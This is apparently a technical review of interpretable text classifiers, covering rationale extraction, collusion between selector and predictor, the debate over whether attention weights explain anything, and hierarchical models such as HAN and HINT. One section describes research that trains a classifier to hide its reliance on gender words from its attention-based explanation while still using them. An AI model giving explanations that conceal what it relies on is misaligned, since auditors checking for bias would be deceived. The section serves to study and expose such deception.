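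The annotated beer test set for appearance has 923 positive reviews and only 13 negative ones. A model that selected sensible phrases in the positive reviews and a hyphen in every negative one would therefore lose almost nothing in token F1.

### Interlocking

A selector and predictor can also get stuck without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a text with two sentences. Sentence 1 is the better evidence, but the selector starts by choosing sentence 2, and the predictor adapts to that choice. The table gives the paper's illustrative losses.

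| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Training begins in the bottom right corner, with a loss of 2. The best outcome is a loss of 1, but the two networks would have to switch together to reach it. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to use sentence 1. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20.

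Switching gradually to sentence 1 does not help either. Suppose the selector keeps sentence 1 in a share π of cases. The average loss is 2 + 8π with a predictor adapted to sentence 2, and 20 − 19π with one adapted to sentence 1. Even if training could always pick the better of these two predictors, the loss would rise from 2 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3 before falling to 1. Training follows decreases in the loss, so the selector stays with sentence 2. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss with the best predictor for each selection policy is a concave function of the selection probabilities. Training can therefore get stuck at a policy that always picks the worse sentence.

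The A2R repair adds a predictor that reads every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. If sentence 1 has a 10% chance of selection, this predictor receives a weak version of it in every text and can learn that it is useful. Training adjusts the selector to help both predictors, and an extra loss term keeps their outputs close. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected text remains, so the final prediction is still based on the rationale.

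Yu and colleagues needed to keep the original predictor because weighted reading can favor the worse sentence. Under certain assumptions its loss is convex, so training won't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But because the predictor benefits from seeing both sentences, the loss can be lowest when the worse one has more weight.

The A2R paper reports better agreement with human judgements on two real datasets, but later comparisons are less encouraging. In Brinner and Zarrieß's tests on film reviews, A2R improved comprehensiveness from 0.21 to 0.32 but worsened sufficiency from −0.02 to 0.11, and token F1 fell slightly. On the abstracts, A2R did worse than the two-player design on both measures of faithfulness. The argument about interlocking is convincing, but these results don't show that A2R reliably improves faithfulness or agreement.

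A simpler approach is to make the predictor learn more slowly, so that it adapts less to early mistakes. The FR paper found that the 2016 design produced its best rationales when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. But this takes careful tuning, which was one motivation for the shared encoder.

**Learning from a larger model.** Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem and expect it to be worse for small networks. They first train a large selector and predictor, the teacher. They then train a smaller pair, the student, to predict the labels while matching the teacher's class probabilities and its probability of keeping each word. The matching starts out soft and becomes stricter as the selections approach a clear yes or no.

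On IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the words kept, this raised the accuracy of BERT Small from 88.1% to 90.6% and that of the smaller BERT Mini from 86.3% to 89.2%, averaged over ten runs. The students also beat ordinary classifiers of the same size that read the full text, which scored 88.9% and 87.7%, but only the students had a teacher to learn from. In an image task, Dai and Goebel trained some students to copy only the teacher's selections and others to copy only its predictions. Copying the selections helped far more, but they did not repeat the test on text.

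Dai and Goebel chose to measure accuracy at a fixed rationale length rather than agreement with people. In their example, a model predicts cancer from the name of a hospital in a radiology report because its training data were biased. Annotators wouldn't mark the hospital's name, yet it is a useful rationale because it gives the reader a reason not to trust the prediction. Their objection to human agreement is fair, but collusion can also produce high accuracy from a short rationale, as the full stop did. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that covert codes remain possible and argue that the teacher's guidance restricts them, but they don't test this. If the teacher had learned to use full stops, the student would presumably copy that too.

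### Spurious correlation

Some misleading words do predict the label. Because the beer ratings are correlated, a model can predict the palate rating quite well by selecting the sentence about aroma. That sentence is related to the palate rating in the data itself, whereas the full stop became informative only through the selector's choices.

If the predictor used the aroma sentence, then a rationale that shows that sentence is faithful, even though the sentence is a bad reason and may lead to a wrong prediction for a beer that smells wonderful but feels thin. A repair therefore has to change what the model relies on. Higher agreement with annotators is reasonable evidence of this change, as long as the rationale is faithful to begin with.

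Jiang and colleagues show the size of the problem by reporting results on both the original beer reviews and the version that Lei and colleagues filtered to weaken the correlations. With about 10% of the words selected, the 2016 design has an average token F1 of 53.7 on the filtered reviews and 28.4 on the originals. HardKuma, which did well on the filtered reviews, scores only 6.8 for palate on the originals. Jiang and colleagues compare against results from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

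Filtering the data works only if somebody knows which correlations to remove and has enough reviews to discard some. Another option is to change the usual goal of choosing the rationale that is most informative about the label, since an aroma sentence can score well on that. Minimum conditional dependence (MCD), which Jiang and colleagues list among recent proposals, instead selects the rationale after which the rest of the text adds the least information about the label. This should favor the palate sentence, because the aroma sentence should add little or nothing once the palate sentence is known, whereas the palate sentence still adds a lot to the aroma sentence. Jiang and colleagues don't include MCD in their comparison, so their results don't show how much it helps.

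### Leakage through encodings

BERT mixes information between words at every layer. If a model deletes "not" from "not dreadful at all" after several layers, the vector for "dreadful" may already contain information from "not". The explanation would then show only "dreadful" beside the prediction "positive", omitting the word that changed the prediction.

The 2016 design avoids leakage because a separate predictor encodes only the kept words. Dai and Goebel's model also avoids it, by setting the dropped words' embeddings to zero before the predictor's encoder starts. Leakage is a risk when the same encoder both classifies the text and deletes words. Jiang and co-authors introduced one such design, YOFO ("You Only Forward Once"), in 2023. It gradually deletes words between the layers of a pretrained language model, and the words that reach the final layer form the rationale. YOFO removes interlocking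 because it has no separate predictor that must adapt to a selector.

YOFO's deletion is incomplete, however. The kept words can no longer draw information from a deleted word, but the deleted word's position still draws information from the kept ones, so it never becomes empty. This caused trouble when Jiang and colleagues wanted MARE to explain several aspects in one pass, because information could then pass between aspects. Their solution, hard deletion, allows two positions to exchange information only if the mask keeps both:

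allowed(i, j) = mᵢ × mⱼ

If the mask for "the acting was dreadful" is 0 1 0 1, "acting" and "dreadful" can exchange information, and the positions for "the" and "was" become zero.

MARE has a separate mask for each aspect. It places one marker per aspect in front of the text, and each marker selects the words that belong to its aspect. In a hotel review with "good place" and "bad service", the location marker would select the first phrase and the service marker the second. Two words can exchange information only if they are selected for the same aspect, so "good" interacts with "place" but not with "bad". A marker can also select nothing if the review doesn't mention its aspect.

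In Jiang and colleagues' tests with the same BERT, replacing YOFO's softer deletion with hard deletion raised token F1 from 69.4 to 92.5 for appearance, from 68.6 to 92.0 for aroma and from 3.9 to 82.0 for palate. YOFO works well with the softer deletion when it handles one aspect at a time, so combining the aspects seems to cause the problem.

But MARE starts hard deletion only at layer 9, and the standard BERT has 12 layers, so the vector for "dreadful" probably already contains information from "not" by the time MARE deletes "not". Jiang and colleagues report accuracy and token F1, neither of which would reveal this leakage. A better test would be to replace the dropped words and check whether the prediction changes.

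### How much of MARE's gain comes from BERT?

Jiang and colleagues' main comparison uses the filtered beer reviews in a "high-sparse" setting, where rationales are about as long as the passages people marked, roughly 12% to 19% of the words. The table gives token F1 averaged over appearance, aroma and palate. RNP is the usual name for the 2016 design by Lei and colleagues.

| Method | Average token F1 |
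|---|---|
| RNP | 65.6 |
| A2R | 64.5 |
| FR | 74.4 |
| YOFO | 86.5 |
| MARE | 88.8 |

MARE is 14.4 points ahead of FR, but they use different kinds of encoder. MARE builds on BERT, which was pretrained on huge amounts of text before being trained on beer reviews. FR, like most earlier work, used GRUs, a type of small recurrent network that predates BERT. YOFO, which also uses a pretrained model, is 12.1 points ahead of FR. Hard deletion and the separate masks can therefore account for only the remaining 2.3 points, although MARE also handles all three aspects with one model.

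The other 12.1 points can't simply be credited to BERT, since MARE with the softer deletion also used BERT and averaged only 47.3. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues tested FR with about 10% of the words kept, and its average token F1 was 58.4 with GRUs but only 30.7 with BERT. They left out the continuity penalty in the BERT runs, which may explain part of the drop, but BERT clearly doesn't improve every selector-predictor model. However, Brinner and Zarrieß mention a BERT version of A2R that outperformed the GRU original in its developers' own tests.

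BERT most likely helps a great deal when the method's design suits it. Deleting words inside the encoder seems to suit it better than giving it a text with words already missing. Separating the effect of BERT from the effect of the design would require running all the methods with the same encoder and the same penalties, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

MARE's advantage is also smaller on hotel reviews than on beer reviews. It averages 56.7 on hotel reviews, compared with 56.0 for YOFO, and YOFO scores higher for service and cleanliness. All of these scores measure agreement, so they don't show whether MARE's explanations are more faithful than FR's.

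### Keeping the classifier away from the rationales

Collusion and interlocking both depend on a predictor that learns from rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 method removes that condition by training the classifier only on complete texts. For each class, the model also outputs a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every word. Training then creates two altered versions of the text:

- One fades out the words with low mask values, by blending their embeddings towards an uninformative filler.
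- The other fades out the words with high mask values and leaves the rest.

The same model classifies both versions. The loss is low if it predicts the correct class from the first version and gives that class a low probability in the second. This applies the third player's idea with a single network in all the roles. Training uses these results to improve the masks, but not to improve the classifier on the altered texts. When a classifier learns only from full reviews, nothing teaches it to treat a lone full stop as "positive", so the masks have no such code to exploit.

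Earlier models often select scattered words because a stronger continuity penalty tends to push them into selecting everything or nothing. Here, each word's score spreads to its neighbours instead. The model outputs a score wᵢ and a width σᵢ for word i, and the mask value of word j is:

mⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−d² / σᵢ) )

The distance d is the number of positions between the two words. With a score of 2 and a width of 3, "dreadful" would add 2 to its own total, 1.43 to the next word's total and 0.53 to the total of the word after that. A strong word therefore brings its neighbours into the rationale, which then looks more like a phrase a person would mark.

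On film reviews, the method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.85, compared with 0.21 for the two-player design and 0.35 for the three-player one. Its sufficiency was −0.03, about the same as the two-player design's. A negative value means the selected words alone gave the correct class a higher probability than the full text did. Token F1 rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, so the large gain was in faithfulness. Classification didn't suffer, with an F1 score of 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and 0.930 for the two-player design. Brinner and Zarrieß attributed the small lead over the ordinary classifier to chance.

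The abstracts were harder for the method. It again had the highest comprehensiveness of all the methods, at 0.70, but its sufficiency of 0.09 was worse than the two-player design's −0.05. It gives high scores to whole phrases, and Brinner and Zarrieß point out that selecting a few strong words scattered through the text is a better strategy for sufficiency.

The training goal closely resembles the two faithfulness measures, so the method was built partly to score well on them. Brinner and Zarrieß also used human annotations to choose which version of each model to test, which helped the agreement scores somewhat.

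## How are word explanations extended to sentences and documents?

Highlighting words doesn't show how a classifier combined them. The most direct remedy is to build the classifier with layers that match the document's structure, so that it weights sentences as well as words. The Hierarchical Attention Network (HAN), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2016, learns both sets of weights from class labels alone. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether such weights explain anything.

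### Two layers of attention

HAN applies attention first to words and then to sentences. The encoder turns word t of sentence i into a vector hᵢₜ of 100 numbers, and the word's attention score measures how well this vector matches the learned pattern c:

scoreᵢₜ = c · tanh(W hᵢₜ + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Softmax turns the scores into word weights αᵢₜ, which give the sentence vector:

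sᵢ = Σₜ αᵢₜ hᵢₜ

A second encoder reads the sentence vectors in both directions and computes a new vector hᵢ for each sentence, which includes information about the sentences around it. The model repeats the attention steps with a separate set of learned numbers. This gives each sentence a weight αᵢ, and the document vector is the weighted sum:

v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

The weights depend on context. In restaurant reviews, "good" mostly received low weights at the lowest rating and higher weights as the rating rose, while "bad" showed the opposite pattern. But the weights contributed only a small part of HAN's accuracy. On IMDB reviews with ten possible ratings, HAN was right 49.4% of the time, against 47.8% for the same network with equal weights. A convolutional network that ignored sentence boundaries reached only 37.6%, so most of the improvement came from HAN's layered structure.

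### Multiplying the weights

Multiplying each word's weight by its sentence's weight seems a natural way to find the most important words in a document. Suppose HAN gives the five sentences of the film review weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.20. The table shows the products for four words, using invented word weights.

| Word | Sentence weight | Word weight | Product | Display value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
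| beautiful | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| funny | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| dreadful | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.49 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.27 |

The products for all 30 words add up to one, so "dreadful" seems to account for 35% of the decision. The last column uses Yang and colleagues' formula for illustrations, which multiplies the word weight by the square root of the sentence weight. They chose it to keep important words in unimportant sentences visible, but it also makes the differences look smaller. The product for "dreadful" is almost nine times that for "beautiful", while its display value is less than three times as large.

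Neither number measures an effect on the prediction. The product would be the exact share of each word's vector in the document vector only if HAN had no second encoder, because that encoder mixes the sentences.

A word's contribution also depends on the content of its vector. If we ignore the second encoder, the final layer might convert the vector for "dreadful" into 4 points in favour of "negative", and the vector for "left" into 0.5 points. With the products as weights, "dreadful" adds 1.40 to the score and "left" adds 0.06. The contribution of "dreadful" is therefore 23 times as large, although its product is only three times as large. "Beautiful" might subtract 0.16 from the score, but attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of the weights would show it in the same colour as "dreadful".

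To measure the effect of a word or sentence, researchers change it, run the model again and compare the predictions. Several groups did this in 2019.

### What happens when the weights change

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Most of the models they tested had a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the text as HAN's does, and one layer of attention over words.

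The agreement test compared the ranking of each text's words by attention with their rankings by gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word) and by deletion (how far the output moves when the word is missing). Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDB reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. On forum posts about hockey and baseball, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14.

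Attention and gradients agreed much more closely when the encoder processed each word separately, with a τ of about 0.65 on IMDB. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder is the problem, because a weight shown on one word belongs to a vector that any word in the text may have influenced. They do not treat gradients as the true measure of importance, and they note that many irrelevant words could lower τ. However, the gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, which noise alone would not explain.

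In the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the weights it gave to words. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words seem to determine the prediction and shifting weight away from them changed it.

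Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. That is true of the words themselves, but the vector at "was" may also contain information from "waste". Both heat maps could then reflect the same evidence, and a reader could not tell.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested HAN and several variants. They set the weight of one or more sentences to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one and reran the final layer. This test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because it checks only whether the weights rank the sentence vectors correctly, whatever those vectors contain.

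Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed HAN's predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since the documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences. But this result doesn't prove that the sentence was unimportant. Removing sentence 3 from the film review doubles the other four weights, so the combined weight of sentences 4 and 5 rises from 0.35 to 0.70. The prediction may well stay negative because the review contains more than one complaint.

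A random sentence was much less effective than the top sentence. In about 8% to 12% of documents, the top sentence changed the decision and the random one did not. The opposite happened in fewer than 3%.

Serrano and Smith's more demanding test removed sentences or words in order of importance until the predicted class changed, which should take fewer removals with a better ranking. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the documents. Many of these decisions therefore depended on something other than the highest attention weights. They concluded that attention gives a noisy indication of importance and does not justify a decision.

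### Weights that a model has learned

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The search chose them separately for each text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. An average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and its success is not surprising. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding another doesn't make it false.

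Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. With equal attention weights, the classification F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. Changing the weights proves little when equal weights work almost as well, so they dropped both news datasets.

They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were quite stable on single sentences from film reviews. They varied a great deal on the records of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights for those records are less surprising.

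Next, they trained a complete model, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. Its loss was:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

A larger λ rewards the adversary more for moving its weights away from the original's. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average. The distance between their weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. So a single trained model can also reach nearly the same predictions with very different weights, although the predictions differed more than Jain and Wallace's search suggested.

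Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversary's weights were as good as the original ones. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word without its context and averages the results using weights it is given. The table gives its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | IMDB | Single sentences | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 |
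| Original attention model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most useful on all three datasets, and the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on two of them. On a fourth dataset, about types of anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals, perhaps because they were closer to the originals there.

These results show that ordinary attention weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words, since the simple classifier is a different model. The adversary is a counterexample, because it predicts well even though its weights are a poor guide to the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. They argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people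 want plausible explanations or faithful ones.

All of this concerns classifying one text at a time. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different weights in those tasks. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) also reports that attention weights matter more in tasks that involve pairs of texts.

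### Hiding a word from the explanation

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately trained a classifier to have misleading attention weights. The classifier distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They skewed the data so that gender helped predict the profession. With normal training, a recurrent model gave 50.3% of its attention to gendered words such as "Ms." and "he", which made up 6.5% of the text.

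Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, −λ log(1 − a), where a is the total attention on the gender words. The penalty is zero when a is zero and grows without limit as a approaches one. After training, the gender words received 0.08% of the attention, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without gender words in the text, accuracy was 93.3%, so the manipulated model was almost certainly still using them. People who saw its attention weights tended to believe it ignored gender.

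The recurrent encoder makes this easy because it carries information about "Ms." into the vectors of the words next to it. The model can then put its weight on those words.

The method reduced accuracy when the forbidden words contained all the evidence. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention on the review itself. The recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

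### What remains of attention as an explanation

Attention weights are still a rough guide to where an ordinarily trained model found its evidence. A person reading a long document could reasonably start with the sentences that HAN weights most heavily, since these affect the decision more often than randomly chosen ones. The weights should be a better guide when each vector represents a single word, as in Jain and Wallace's simpler encoder.

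A low attention weight is much weaker evidence. It cannot establish that a model ignored a word, which someone checking for gender bias needs to know. The same caution applies to HINT, which also uses attention weights.

Jain and Wallace recommend looking at models that keep only a small part of the input, such as the one Lei and colleagues designed in 2016, though its selector can still make poor selections.

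### Sentences that people have marked

HAN has to work out from document labels which sentences matter. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a model on marked sentences as well. It first learns to label each sentence as a positive rationale, a negative rationale or neutral. It then adds up the sentence vectors, each multiplied by a weight:

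document vector = Σⱼ xⱼ × max(p_pos, p_neg)

Here xⱼ is the vector of sentence j, and p_pos and p_neg are the probabilities that the sentence is a positive or negative rationale. If sentence 4 of the film review, "Nothing in the second half follows from the first", had a p_neg of 0.80 and a p_pos of 0.05, its weight would be 0.80. HAN's sentence weights must add up to one, but in this model every sentence could have a high weight. The model also gives each sentence a polarity, which HAN does not.

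Zhang and colleagues compared training on marked sentences with a version that learned HAN-style sentence attention from document labels only. On film reviews, accuracy was 87.1% when the sentence vectors were simply added up, 86.7% with attention and 90.4% with marked sentences, so attention brought no benefit there. The other tests involved judging the reliability of medical trials from full articles of about 300 sentences. On whether a trial had assigned patients to treatments at random, accuracy was 72.6% with a plain sum, 74.1% with attention and 77.4% with marked sentences.

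Whole sentences help because they keep context that single words lose. One of the model's rationales for a negative review of *The English Patient* is the reviewer's statement that the film's only redeeming qualities are the fine acting and the beautiful desert cinematography. Highlighting only "fine" and "beautiful" would make this look like praise.

However, marking sentences takes work, and the film reviews had an average of eight marked sentences each. Zhang and colleagues also go too far in saying that the sentences with the highest probabilities influenced the decision most by construction. A sentence's effect also depends on how the final layer uses its vector, so a sentence with a large weight can have a small effect, as in HAN.

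### Paragraphs in human rights cases

Court judgments are so long that even sentences may be inconveniently small units for explanations. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each of which sets out its facts in a list of paragraphs. The model predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state has allegedly violated, and a mask selects the paragraphs that serve as the rationale.

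They trained the paragraph selection with constraints, which are extra loss terms. Alongside the usual penalties on long and broken-up rationales, they used a comprehensiveness constraint, which discourages dropping paragraphs that contain useful evidence. They also added a new constraint, singularity, which requires the selected paragraphs to work better than other selections of the same size.

Some constraints from word-level research did not carry over. Continuity makes sense for words because an opinion is usually a phrase, but the relevant facts of a case can be many paragraphs apart. Comprehensiveness had to be reformulated because one case can involve several articles. The singularity constraint improved the rationales, even compared with training on imperfect labels for the relevant paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues still considered the task very difficult and saw much room for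 improvement.

### Phrases built from shorter phrases

*Multi-Granular Text Encoding for Self-Explaining Categorization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses phrases, which lie between words and sentences, as the basic units of explanation. It represents them as n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. Sentence 3 has six words and contains 21 n-grams, from single words such as "dreadful" through "simply dreadful" to the whole sentence. The model arranges the n-grams in a hierarchy and computes the vectors of longer ones from those of shorter ones. It combines the vectors with a tree-structured LSTM, a recurrent network that follows the branches of a tree instead of reading from left to right.

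Each n-gram's vector is independent of its context, so the vector for "simply dreadful" contains nothing from the rest of the review. This avoids the main problem with attention over a recurrent encoder. The model can still capture negation, because "not dreadful at all" has its own vector.

Wang and colleagues report that their model classifies diseases from medical text more accurately than a recurrent and a convolutional network, and that it is smaller and more efficient. They call the extracted evidence intuitive, which is a claim about its plausibility. An n-gram must be a run of consecutive words, so it would suit a diagnosis stated in a single phrase better than a complaint that depends on sentences at opposite ends of a review.

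### Predicting the label from topics

The explanations so far point to places in the text, whereas Scholar, a model from *Neural Models for Documents with Metadata* (Card, Tan and Smith, 2018), summarises the whole document. It is a neural topic model that can also predict a label. An encoder turns the document's word counts into a topic distribution, which the model uses to reconstruct the words and predict the class. Unlike latent Dirichlet allocation, which doesn't use labels, Scholar is trained on both tasks, and this pushes its topics towards subjects that help predict the label.

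Suppose Scholar has learned three topics from film reviews, whose most probable words are "mess, plot, dull", "cast, warm, performance" and "lens, light, colour". It gives our review proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a linear final layer, the topics might have weights of 3, −2 and −1 for the negative class. The score would then be:

0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

A score of 0.7 means a probability of 0.67 that the review is negative. Each topic's contribution is an exact part of the calculation, unlike the products of HAN's weights. But a person still has to interpret the word lists. The first topic also combines a subject with an opinion, so its contribution doesn't distinguish "this is about the plot" from "this is negative".

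Scholar also explains only the document as a whole. It uses word counts, which don't record whether "dreadful" described the plot or the photography, and reordering the sentences would not change its output.

### Hierarchies built after training

Post-hoc methods can also explain a text at several levels. HEDGE (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it into smaller spans where the two sides interact least. For the film review, it might first separate the praise from the complaints and later separate "simply dreadful" from "But the plot is". It scores each span by the classification margin, which is how much higher the model scores the predicted class than the next most likely one. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) note that splitting from the top down is more practical for long texts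 than merging single words.

HEDGE measures how the model responds to each span, but its tree is a product of the explanation method. The classifier may not have combined sentences in the order the tree groups them. HAN does process sentences as a stage in its calculation, but attention weights do not measure how much each sentence affects the prediction.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues extended the idea to models that write summaries or answer questions. Such a model outputs text instead of a class probability, so their method, MExGen, first needs a number that shows how altering the input affects the output. This can be the probability of the original output or, if the model returns only text, the similarity between the original output and the output from the altered input. MExGen then scores whole sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

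This saves a lot of computation. If the method removed one unit at a time from the film review, it would run the model five times for the sentences. Splitting sentence 3 into its six words would leave ten units, including the other four sentences, and need ten more runs. The total would be 15 runs, compared with 30 for scoring every word separately. The saving grows with document length because most sentences never need splitting.

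Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by altering up to 20% of the input text, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and measuring how much the output changed. Their best variant's rankings produced larger changes than those of PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, in all five combinations of model and dataset. The margin ranged from clear (14.7 against 10.7 for a small summariser of news articles) to slight (31.7 against 30.7 for a large one).

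They also asked 88 machine learning practitioners to compare explanations of summaries. The participants showed no significant preference between explanations that scored only whole sentences and those that also scored phrases. This gives some reason to doubt that adding levels automatically makes an explanation more useful, though readers of a classifier's explanations might have different preferences.

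## How does HINT explain a decision through words, sentences and topics?

HINT, short for Hierarchical Interpretable Neural Text classifier, gives every sentence its own topic distribution, which links topics to specific places in the text. Scholar finds topics but can't make that link, and HAN's attention weights point to words and sentences without identifying their subjects. Yan and colleagues built HINT with two branches that process each sentence in parallel. The context branch computes a vector that should capture the evidence for the class, while the topic branch computes the topic distribution, which should capture the subject whatever the class. HINT then mixes the context vectors, giving more weight to sentences with similar topics, and classifies the result.

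A shortened film review is enough to follow the steps:

> (1) The plot is simply dreadful. (2) Both leads are warm and funny. (3) Nothing in the second half follows from the first.

### The context branch

The context branch is almost the same as the word level of HAN. Every word starts as a pretrained embedding of 300 numbers. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence forwards and backwards, turns word j of sentence i into a vector hᵢⱼ, which also has 300 numbers. HAN's attention formula, with a learned vector γ as the pattern for "informative word", then gives each word a weight αᵢⱼ. The weighted sum is the sentence's context vector:

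sᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ

This branch learns mainly from the class labels, so γ should come to match words that help predict the class, such as "dreadful" in sentence 1.

HINT is easier to explain than HAN because it has no second encoder to mix the sentences before the final weighting. Its BiLSTM restarts for every sentence, so s₁ depends only on the five words of sentence 1. Within a sentence, the BiLSTM still mixes information between words, so the vector at "dreadful" also contains information from "plot".

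### The topic branch

The topic branch goes back to the plain word embeddings, which contain nothing from the surrounding words. It computes a second set of word weights, β, to find the words that identify the subject. The appendix by Yan and colleagues describes these steps:

1. Average the embeddings of the sentence's words, weighted by TF-IDF. This standard score is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection, so "plot" counts for more than "the".
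2. Feed the average into two small networks. One outputs a mean μ and the other a variance σ² for each of 300 numbers.
3. Draw random noise ε and compute ω = softmax(μ + σ × ε).
4. Compare ω with the embedding xᵢⱼ of each word by computing ω · xᵢⱼ. Replace negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU) and apply softmax across the sentence. This gives the weights βᵢⱼ.
5. Add up the weighted embeddings: rᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ.

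The weights include random noise, so the topics can't depend on one exact set of weights during training. Models of this type usually set the noise to zero after training, but Yan and colleagues don't specify whether they do so when generating explanations. If the noise stays on, the same review could get slightly different topic words each time.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, turns rᵢ into topics:

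zᵢ = softmax(A rᵢ + a)

r′ᵢ = tanh(B zᵢ + b)

The encoder matrix A compresses the 300 numbers of the sentence vector into a topic distribution zᵢ, with one probability per topic. The decoder matrix B then approximately rebuilds the vector from those probabilities alone. The number of topics is fixed in advance at 50 for film reviews and for patient reviews from Yelp, and at 30 for *Guardian* news articles.

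Suppose there are only two topics, one about plots and one about acting. In sentence 1, β gives "plot" a weight of 0.35 and "dreadful" 0.25. The embedding of "plot" scores 6 against the plot topic's part of A and −0.3 against the acting topic's part, while "dreadful" scores 0.4 against both. If the other words score zero, and we ignore the constant a, the topic scores are:

plot: 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 2.2

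acting: 0.35 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 0.4 ≈ 0

Softmax turns these scores into a topic distribution of (0.9, 0.1). "Dreadful" raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change this distribution. If the branch works as intended, opinion words should have no effect on the topic.

### The evidence lower bound

Nobody labels the topics, so the topic branch needs a training goal of its own. The natural goal is to make the training sentences as probable as possible under the model. Statisticians call that probability the evidence. Computing it would mean averaging over every possible value of the random vector ω, which isn't feasible. Variational inference replaces it with a number that the model can compute and that never exceeds the logarithm of the evidence:

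log evidence ≥ average reconstruction score − KL(q ‖ p)

This number is the evidence lower bound. The reconstruction score measures how well the decoder rebuilds the sentences. The network has learned the distribution q, with its means and variances, while p is a normal distribution fixed beforehand. KL, which also appears in the information bottleneck, measures the distance between distributions.

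For a single number, with p as the standard normal distribution, the distance is:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is 0.82. It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the network can't remove the noise by setting σ to zero. To raise the bound, the network must therefore find topics that rebuild the sentences well even though the word weights stay somewhat random.

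None of this uses the class labels, so a topic helps if it makes sentences easier to rebuild, whether or not it separates good reviews from bad ones.

### Keeping context and topics apart

Two branches that read the same sentence could learn the same thing. Yan and colleagues discourage this with a regulariser, an extra loss term that favours certain solutions. It penalises overlap between the rebuilt topic vector and the context vector:

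R₁ = Σᵢ |r′ᵢ · sᵢ|

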